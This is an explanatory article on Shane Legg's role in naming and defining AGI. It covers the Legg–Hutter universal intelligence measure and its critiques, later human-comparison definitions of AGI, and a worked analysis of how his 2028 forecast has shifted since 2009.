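# Shane Legg's influence on how AGI is defined, forecast and pursued

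## Who is Shane Legg, and how did he define intelligence?

Shane Legg is a machine learning researcher from New Zealand who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and is now Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can, although authors disagree about exactly what qualifies. Legg suggested the name to the researcher who then spread it, and with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter he wrote a mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to any machine. Since 2009 he has publicly maintained that AGI will arrive around 2025 to 2028.

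Legg's master's thesis at the University of Auckland dealt with Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to explanations that can be written as shorter computer programs. This idea is central to his later definition of intelligence. He worked at Webmind, a startup founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and then took a doctorate at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, where Hutter supervised his 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the following year, and Google bought it in 2014. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) that Legg was still Chief AGI Scientist in September 2026, when he also became joint head of the new DeepMind Institute with Hassabis and the Google executive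 James Manyika. The institute is intended as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026).

### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term before Legg, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper warning that self-replicating factories and automated armies could set off a new arms race. He defined it as AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take a person's place in essentially any industrial or military operation. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

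Legg independently came up with the same words about five years later, as Goertzel recounts in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, his former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but liked the alternatives less. One was "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, but it implied that all other AI was weak, even a chess computer that beats champions. Philosophers also already used it for the claim that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The new name also echoed the "g factor", psychologists' term for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. In a later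 interview, Goertzel partly credited that reasoning to a colleague named Peter.

Goertzel says the book came out in 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the popularisation of the term to 2007. Both dates aside, Goertzel was the one who popularised it. He and Bruce Klein organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference series followed from 2008. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalled discovering at the workshop that many AI researchers had ambitions of this kind but kept quiet about them because of the "reputation risk". Legg has described the subject's standing in those years as "lunatic fringe", a phrase the host quotes in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025).

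Google DeepMind's *The road to AGI* (2022), an earlier episode of the same podcast, is too generous in introducing Legg as the man who coined the phrase. Legg credits the 1997 paper, which he says nobody in his circle knew about at the time. He also told Google DeepMind that he had meant AGI as the name of a field of study and had therefore left it undefined. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, so the term came to mean a kind of machine and needed a definition. Legg now thinks that leaving it undefined may have been a mistake, though he did define intelligence in those years.

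### One sentence drawn from ten definitions

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter began with the problem that nobody really knows what intelligence is, which they considered especially acute for machines whose senses, speed and environments are nothing like ours. They wanted an absolute scale, unlike IQ, which scores a person relative to a group. A relative score suits machines poorly because they can differ from one another by orders of magnitude, and the whole distribution shifts as technology improves.

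Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions by psychologists, including those of Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, David Wechsler, whose tests remain in wide use, and the American Psychological Association. Binet stressed judgement and adapting to circumstances. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill at achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own culture. Legg and Hutter then looked for common features. In all ten definitions, an individual is dealing with an environment or problem outside itself. The individual can do well or badly, which implies a goal, though the definitions don't specify which one. The stress on learning and adaptation also implies that the individual does not know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve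 goals in a wide range ..."

Some of this agreement comes from selection, since Legg and Hutter chose ten definitions that they thought already shared a perspective. They also discussed others that fit less neatly, such as a statement signed by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a general capability including reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter answered that these capacities help an agent reach its goals, and that intelligence is the effect of having such capacities, whichever ones a particular agent has. Because their definition is about results and leaves open how the agent gets them, it can cover people, dogs and chess programs.

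### Building the formula

The mathematical version turns each part of that sentence into a symbol. An agent, π, and an environment, μ, take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. π gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far, and μ does the same for the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what is inside the agent, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

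Their example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time, whereas zero and two are each right only a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

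Legg and Hutter included reward because the agent needs some way to learn what its goal is. Explaining the goal in words would require an agent that understands language, so they used reward to convey it, as animal trainers do. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, so setting a different task means changing the environment.

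The next part of the definition, V, measures the agent's success in a single environment. Success could be the sum of the agent's rewards, but that sum depends on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 turns the second is ahead, 936 to about 900. The usual fix is to discount later rewards by a fixed rate, but the rate then determines how far ahead the agent should plan (about 20 turns at a rate of 0.95), and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. To avoid a parameter that someone has to choose, Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward, over an unlimited future, can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is then the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number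 between 0 and 1.

The formal definition takes "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can specify the probabilities of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't all count equally, and the definition needs a rule for weighting them.

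Legg and Hutter based their rule of giving simpler environments more weight on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests already depend on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value, 58, would be marked wrong because the polynomial is needlessly complicated. An agent that prefers simple explanations should therefore do well on average, and the weighting ensures that it does.

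Legg and Hutter measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity because, in general, no program much shorter than the string will print it. The length depends on the computer that runs the program, which they call the reference machine. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits. They expected this number to be small for reasonable machines, an assumption critics have since challenged. For an environment μ, K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest description from which a computer could run it. An environment can be complex without being difficult, for example if it is intricate but gives full reward whatever the agent does.

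An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the sum of its success in every environment, each multiplied by that environment's weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits, and the 10-bit one was chess. A generalist does fairly well in the first two and badly at chess, while a specialist plays perfect chess and can do nothing else.

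| Environment | Complexity K | Weight | Generalist's V | Specialist's V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Υ** | | | **about 0.175** | **about 0.001** |

The generalist's total is 0.6/4 + 0.4/16 + 0.1/1024, and most of it comes from the first term. The specialist gets 1/1024. If the generalist improved in the simplest environment from 0.600 to 0.604, its total would rise by slightly more than the specialist's entire score for perfect chess. Real chess needs a far longer program than ten bits, so the specialist's actual score would be much lower.

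### Which agents score high

This is why Deep Blue, IBM's championship-level chess computer, scores very low. Its V for chess is very high, but chess has a tiny weight and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner, one that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. That learner can exploit at least some pattern in a great many environments. But it fails in a game that rewards only doing the opposite of its previous move, because its table has no record of that move. With a longer memory it succeeds, and its Υ goes up. If it also plans two steps ahead, it can learn to climb a slide, which earns nothing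 at the time, for the reward of sliding down. For agents this simple, their ranking by Υ agrees with common sense. For more complicated ones, Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to prove which of two scores higher, and they don't know where a human would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so humans might score lower than one would think. Because the human level on the scale is unknown, the formula alone is not enough to determine when a machine has become an AGI.

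AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described some years earlier, ranks highest on the scale. On every turn, AIXI considers all the computable environments it might be in, weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, works through every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Υ measures expected reward using the same simplicity weights, so no agent can score higher than AIXI. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match the equations for AIXI, so AIXI's first place was built into the measure. A good part of the mathematics was therefore Hutter's before Legg worked on it.

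Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact value of Υ, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and said they were offering a definition, with a practical test to come later. They compared their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, but in practice one can only check for a finite list of regularities, so a sequence might pass every check and still contain a pattern. If randomness were defined as passing the checks, people could construct sequences that passed without being random. Legg and Hutter thought it better to keep the definition independent of the tests and improve the tests.

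### Who took it up

A short description of the measure was in print by 2005 and led to two articles in the popular science press. The full paper followed in December 2007. The first researchers to build on the measure came largely from the small community around Goertzel's conferences. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that Hutter was a major force there. At the 2010 conference, Goertzel presented a paper with a variation on Legg and Hutter's measure, a formal definition that separates how general an agent's intelligence is from how much of it the agent has. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work.

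There is less public evidence of the 2007 paper's influence inside DeepMind. The 2022 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast lists it as further reading, alongside the company's work on MuZero, a program that mastered several board games without being told the rules. The list credits Legg but not Hutter.

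## Are Legg's definitions too abstract to use?

The 2007 formula is too abstract to show whether a particular machine has reached AGI, and Legg no longer proposes using it that way. His later definitions, which compare machines with people, are easier to test, but the result depends on which people and tasks one picks.

### Approximating a score that nobody can compute

Legg and Hutter left a practical test of Υ for later but sketched how one might work. It could run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and weight the results by a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity that is computable because it also counts a program's running time.

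Legg built a test of this kind with Joel Veness of the University of Alberta soon after DeepMind's founding. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test avoids calculating complexity by generating each environment as a program whose bits are picked at random. Each extra bit halves the chance of producing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often, much as the formula requires. The tester then runs the agent in each sampled environment and averages the rewards.

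The programs were written in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction for producing random output. On each turn the program read the agent's past actions and returned a reward and an observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in a turn, which left about 90% of them. They ran each program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

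Most of the agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 turns, they ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest. An agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations did better, and three versions of Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the long-run value of actions, did better still. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It did worse in shorter trials because its complicated model of the world was slow to learn. Its score rose consistently when it did more planning per turn.

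So a computable variant of Υ can rank simple learning programs sensibly. But Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine, with minor variations, and tested no people. They mentioned a related test by other researchers in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspected that the test's randomly patterned environments suited algorithms. If they were right, a score from abstract environments may reveal little about the abilities people use in everyday life.

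### Which reference machine?

Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of the same two agents, because program lengths, and so the weights, depend on it. In the previous section's toy example, the generalist scored about 0.175 and the chess specialist about 0.001, because describing chess took 10 bits. If the reference machine instead has the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits and the other two environments 4 and 10. The specialist would then score 1/4, or 0.25, and the generalist 0.1/4 + 0.6/16 + 0.4/1024, or about 0.063.

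Legg and Hutter acknowledged this in 2007. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between those would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. But a switch that adds ten bits to an environment's complexity reduces its weight by a factor of 1,024. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The choice of reference machine determines which environments fall into that small group.

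Hutter himself later helped show how bad the problem can get. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) called the measure "entirely subjective" and proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Conversely, an AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Suppose an environment gives zero reward forever if an agent's first action is the one this AIXI would choose, and full reward forever otherwise. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

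Nobody has found a principled way to say which universal machines are natural. This makes it hard to dismiss Leike and Hutter's examples on the grounds that nobody would pick such machines, even though both agree that the examples are unnatural. One earlier attempt tried to weight all universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from a standard one, but someone still has to choose the standard.

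Legg and Veness treated the choice of machine as a practical one. A simple machine leads to small logical and mathematical puzzles, like those in IQ tests. A complicated machine could imitate the real world, with each challenge coming up about as often in the test as in life, but it would be much harder to build. They used a simple machine for their first tests. Twelve years later, Legg favoured the realistic option.

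### Does Occam's razor justify the weights?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the reasoning behind the weights. They welcome judging decisions across many environments, but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely than complex ones. People differ widely over what "simple" means, and the world contains both simple and complex things, from elementary particles to galaxies.

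Legg and Hutter defended Occam's razor partly as a standard of good reasoning, though good reasoning can lead to a bad result. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, and a player who says yes wins the note. By the 13th note a sensible player will say yes, not knowing that this time the man will shoot anyone who does. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, and they wanted weights that reward such reasoning on average. This makes the razor part of what they mean by intelligence, so the argument will not persuade someone who already doubts it.

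Dropping the weights doesn't work either, because no agent would then rank above any other. Decision theory, which Dominitz and Manski prefer, starts by discarding any option that does no better than some alternative in every possible environment and worse in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this step eliminates no agent when all computable environments are possible, because for any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second. Equal weights are also impossible, so some environments have to count for more than others. The remaining objection is that program length on an arbitrary machine is a doubtful way to select them.

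### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn. A program can get the same skill from its designers' knowledge or from a huge amount of training data, and may fail when the task changes. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has seen. Chollet put this into practice with ARC, a set of puzzles that requires only knowledge close to what people have innately, so that people and machines start with similar knowledge.

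Legg and Hutter define intelligence only by results. They considered a machine that looks up every answer in an unfeasibly large table, and said its inefficiency would not matter if it coped with a wide range of environments. Their measure, Υ, partly reflects the learning efficiency Chollet wants to measure, because a slow learner misses early rewards. But it does not penalize an agent for knowledge its designers built in.

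I would not treat these as two answers to one question.

Υ measures what a finished agent can achieve, while Chollet's definition measures how much knowledge and experience the agent needed to reach that level. Achievement is the more direct guide to whether a machine can do what people can do, although one of the things people can do is learn something new. The survey *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes Chollet's definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's, and notes that both equate simplicity with generality.

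### Legg's turn to human intelligence

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg conceded the point about the reference machine, calling it "sort of an unresolved part of the whole problem". He said that since the choice is free, the natural reference point is human intelligence in an environment like ours. We know that human intelligence is possible and has changed the world, he added, and machines that matched it would transform the economy.

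He now defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, and proposed testing for it in two stages. The machine would first have to match human performance on a very broad suite of tests. People would then look for something that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they failed despite real effort, Legg would conclude that AGI had probably arrived. He said the benchmarks of the time neglected the understanding of streaming video and episodic memory, which lets a person remember today's conversation tomorrow.

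The same year, eight Google DeepMind researchers, Legg among them, proposed a graded scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, derived six principles from existing definitions:

- Judge what a system can do, whatever the process behind it.
- Measure both how well it performs and how general it is.
- Require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones.
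- Count what it could do, even if nobody has deployed it.
- Choose tasks that people value in real life.
- Define stages along the way, not a single endpoint.

On their scale, a "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that systems from about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they also criticised the scale for having five grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general.

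On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Legg used two thresholds for AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Machines need not acquire these abilities in that order. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, mentions AI systems that have produced research-level mathematical proofs, yet considers current models not general enough to be AGI. The report still uses the 2007 measure as theoretical background, but describes this use as "not literal".

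Google DeepMind's most detailed plan for testing is *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), published that March with Legg as the last of thirteen authors. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report where each system ranks among the adults on each faculty. The paper shows such results only for hypothetical systems. Good tests were still largely missing for learning, attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition.

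A rival proposal already had scores for real systems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests of ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10%, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in two areas and zero in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says this approach benefits from a precise comparison group and a century of test construction, but points out that adapting and weighting the tests for AI still involves discretion.

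### Which people, which tasks and how long a search?

| Definition | Comparison group | What a system must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults | Reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks |
| Minimal AGI, Legg | Most people | Do the cognitive tasks they can typically do |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | The median person today | Match that person on most cognitive tasks |
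| Ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | No single pass mark; a percentile for each faculty |
| AGI score, Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Score 100% across ten abilities |

Genewein and colleagues equate their median person with the Competent level, but that level refers to skilled adults, and the two groups can differ widely. A skilled adult translating Japanese into English knows both languages, whereas the median person in the world can't do it at all. A typical person might also fail a test that requires typical performance on all ten faculties, since half of all people fall below the median on any one. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger, but still a minority.

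*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define AGI because there is no canonical set of tasks and no agreed way to combine the results. Minimal AGI avoids the second problem because it allows no gaps, so a machine passes or fails regardless of how the tasks are weighted. It therefore needs no equivalent of the reference machine. A score of 100% doesn't depend on the weights either, but a score such as 57% does. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and "most tasks" is harder to pin down because splitting one task into five changes what counts as most. Burnell and colleagues also note that a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system may search the internet. They would at least give the people taking the quiz the same tools.

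The search for failures can always continue. In the 2023 interview, Legg asked only for "some effort", without saying how many people should search or for how long. He accepted that a machine might have a gap nobody had found, and said it would be an AGI for all practical purposes. He and Hutter had accepted the same limit for tests of randomness. Private tests and hostile testers make it harder to build a machine that passes without being an AGI. Still, such a definition is better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it, since one clear failure at something most people can do shows that a machine isn't an AGI.

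### The dispute of September 2026

The choice of definition mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Legg called this premature, even by OpenAI's own definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this definition without being a minimal AGI if it beat professionals at most paid work but failed at something nearly everyone can do. One that only matched typical people at everything would be a minimal AGI, but it would not meet the charter's definition because it would not outperform skilled professionals, such as good accountants.

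The DeepMind Institute, which Legg jointly heads, requires AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Taken literally, this includes what the brains of exceptional scientists can do, so the definition is closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI. A machine could therefore meet Legg's minimal threshold and still not count as AGI under the institute's definition.

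## What does Legg's 2028 forecast say, and how has it been used?

Legg currently forecasts that minimal AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks most people can, will probably exist before 2028. He put the chance at 65% in November 2026, after three years of saying 50%. His forecasts have mentioned 2028 since 2009, but what he meant by the date has changed. Because he repeated the same odds as the deadline got closer, he had in effect become considerably more optimistic about the date even before he raised them.

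### The record since 2009

Legg used to review his predictions on his blog at the end of each year. In the 2009 review, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025, and that he had now tried to work out a full probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, but the average was 2028 because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

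| Date | Target | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Likeliest year 2025, average 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011 | Human-level AGI | Log-normal curve, likeliest year 2025, average 2028 |
| October 2023 | A machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
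| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI |
| September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

Both 2011 forecasts were conditional on no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, interrupting progress. Legg gave the 2023 figure in his interview with Patel. He gave the December 2025 figure on Google DeepMind's podcast, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS covered the September 2026 statement in *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI* (2026). Digg reported the latest figure in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

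In two of the three early versions, 2028 is an average. In the 2011 interview and everything since 2023, it is the year by which Legg thinks AGI is as likely as not. It is also unclear whether "by 2028" includes 2028 itself. Legg seemed to include it in 2023, when he joked to Patel that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong. Digg's wording, "before 2028", puts the deadline a year earlier. Taken literally, it means that Legg both raised the odds and shortened the deadline in November.

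### Why the 2020s?

Legg told Patel that he formed the belief around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. (At the end of 2010, he had dated the prediction to 1999, the year the book came out.) He accepted Kurzweil's claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for at least a few decades. An algorithm that improves with more computing power and data becomes more valuable as both get cheaper, so researchers have a growing incentive to look for one. Once they find one, computing power and data become more valuable, which attracts further investment.

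Legg arrived at the date by extending the trends. If researchers found such algorithms, at some point in the 2020s they could train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Legg expected "big things" to start happening then and eventually lead to AGI. He said AI had reached this first step by 2023.

That part of the argument has held up well, since language models now train on trillions of words and word fragments. But it narrows the date only to a decade. It doesn't determine how long it takes to get from a model trained on more than a lifetime's data to an AGI, so Legg's choice of 2028 over, say, 2035 was a judgement. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 2029, which makes Legg's forecast less independent than it may look.

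Legg's 2023 account also differs from his 2009 post, which discusses computing power at length but not the growth of data. The post's other main argument is that neuroscientists were finding that the brain learns from reward much as some machine learning programs do, which Legg took as a hint that such programs could be part of an AGI. He thought computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer. The hard part was the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which nobody understood well. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years, before neuroscience could explain how the cortex itself works.

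### Has the forecast really stayed the same?

The version from 31 December 2011 is precise enough to check. A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, and its likeliest value and its average are enough to determine the whole curve. Counting from the start of 2012, Legg's likeliest date (the start of 2025) was 13 years away and his average (the start of 2028) was 16. The standard formulas, with μ and σ as the curve's two parameters, are:

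mode = e^(μ − σ²)

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the second by the first gives 16/13 = e^(3σ²/2), so σ is about 0.37. The median, e^μ, is then 14.9 years, so on this curve AGI had an even chance of arriving by late 2026.

Each year that passes without AGI rules out part of the probability curve, and the remaining dates become proportionally more likely. The table below makes this adjustment for the dates on which Legg spoke. He did not publish these percentages, which are calculated from his 2011 figures.

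| No AGI by | 2011 curve: before 2028 | 2011 curve: by the end of 2028 | What Legg said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2011 | 57% | 64% | The curve itself |
| October 2023 | 42% | 51% | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | 26% | 37% | 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026 | 17% | 30% | 50% by 2028 |
| 25 November 2026 | 15% | 28% | 65% before 2028 |
| End of 2026 | 14% | 27% | |

In October 2023, Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which was almost exactly what his old curve implied, if 2028 itself counts. But by November 2026, his probability was more than four times what the curve implied for the same period.

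The gap doesn't depend much on the log-normal shape. In the 2011 interview, Legg put 40 percentage points of probability between 2018 and 2028. Spread evenly, that is about four points a year, which leaves 58 points after the end of 2026, including 8 in 2027 and 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the chance of it arriving by the end of 2028 would then be 8 out of 58, or about 14%.

An easier target can't explain the gap in the table, which opened after October 2023, because the definition Legg gave that month is nearly the same as minimal AGI. If anything, his test has become stricter since. He had asked for just "some effort" to find failures, but by December 2025, according to The Decoder, he wanted teams to search for months with full access to the system's workings. The target may have become easier before then, since Legg did not define "roughly human level" in 2009 and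 in 2011 called "human level" a rather vague term. If he originally meant something close to full AGI, his forecast has slipped, because in December 2025 he expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years later, in the early 2030s.

The remaining explanation is new evidence, and there was plenty. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had all expected too little. Legg may also have kept saying 50% because it was a familiar round number, without working it out again each year. His move to 65% in November 2026 suggests that he reconsidered it then.

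### Shulman's objection

In the first comment under the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term consequences of AI, objected that Legg's range was too narrow. He doubted that most people with comparable ability and knowledge would give dates so close together. He argued that Legg could be 90% sure of a date between 2018 and 2036 only if he had a good explanation of why others had reached different conclusions.

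Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, wanted to use it for AGI and also thought about exponential growth in computing. Those he had asked gave estimates roughly similar to his, though he admitted selection bias was quite likely. Shulman then said that the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." He thought cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI, but told Shulman, who had asked, that he had not read a lot of it.

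Shulman made the stronger argument. Legg's reply limits the relevant experts to people who already accept most of his premises, so their agreement is weak evidence that the premises are right. An expert's disagreement is a reason to widen a forecast's range, even if the forecaster thinks the expert is probably mistaken.

Legg's answers in the 2011 interview were more cautious than the log-normal curve he published that December. In the interview he gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2050, but the curve leaves only about half a percent for those years. He described the December forecast as unchanged, which is fair compared with 2009 but not with the interview. His original range has not yet run out. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036, Legg's forecast will have missed an outcome he considered very unlikely. If it has not arrived by 2028, that would be little evidence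 about his judgement either way, because he gave that date only a 50% chance.

### The predictions that have come due

Some of Legg's other predictions can already be checked. In 2009 he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 FLOPS (calculations per second) by 2020. Fugaku in Japan, the fastest that year, reached about 4.4 × 10^17 on LINPACK, the benchmark Legg had used for his graph. Frontier in the US passed 10^18 in 2022. An error of two years is a good result for an eleven-year extrapolation, especially since people had told him in both 1990 and 2000 that such growth couldn't last another decade.

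On the last day of 2011, Legg added that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. When the eight years were up, readers noted that researchers had built rudimentary learned versions of each ability but apparently hadn't tried to combine them. Some later proposed Gato as a match, a 2022 DeepMind model that could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Gato was more than two years late and did not process sound. It also came from Legg's own company, so he could influence whether his prediction came true.

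His guess about a substitute for the cortex is harder to judge. By 2019, large neural networks trained to predict text were doing some of what he had in mind, but most of the techniques he listed, such as liquid computation models and slow feature analysis, had little to do with those networks. He also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did. In September 2026, Brockman and Huang said it had arrived, and Legg himself denied it.

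### How others have used it

People who cite the forecast tend to reduce it to a single year, though not always the same one. The blogger Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, put "2025!" in the headline, although the text also gave the 90% range. Patel's title for the 2023 interview includes "2028 AGI". Al Fin's post also said that Legg expected computers with 10^18 FLOPS to be commonplace by 2020, but Legg had meant a single record-breaking machine.

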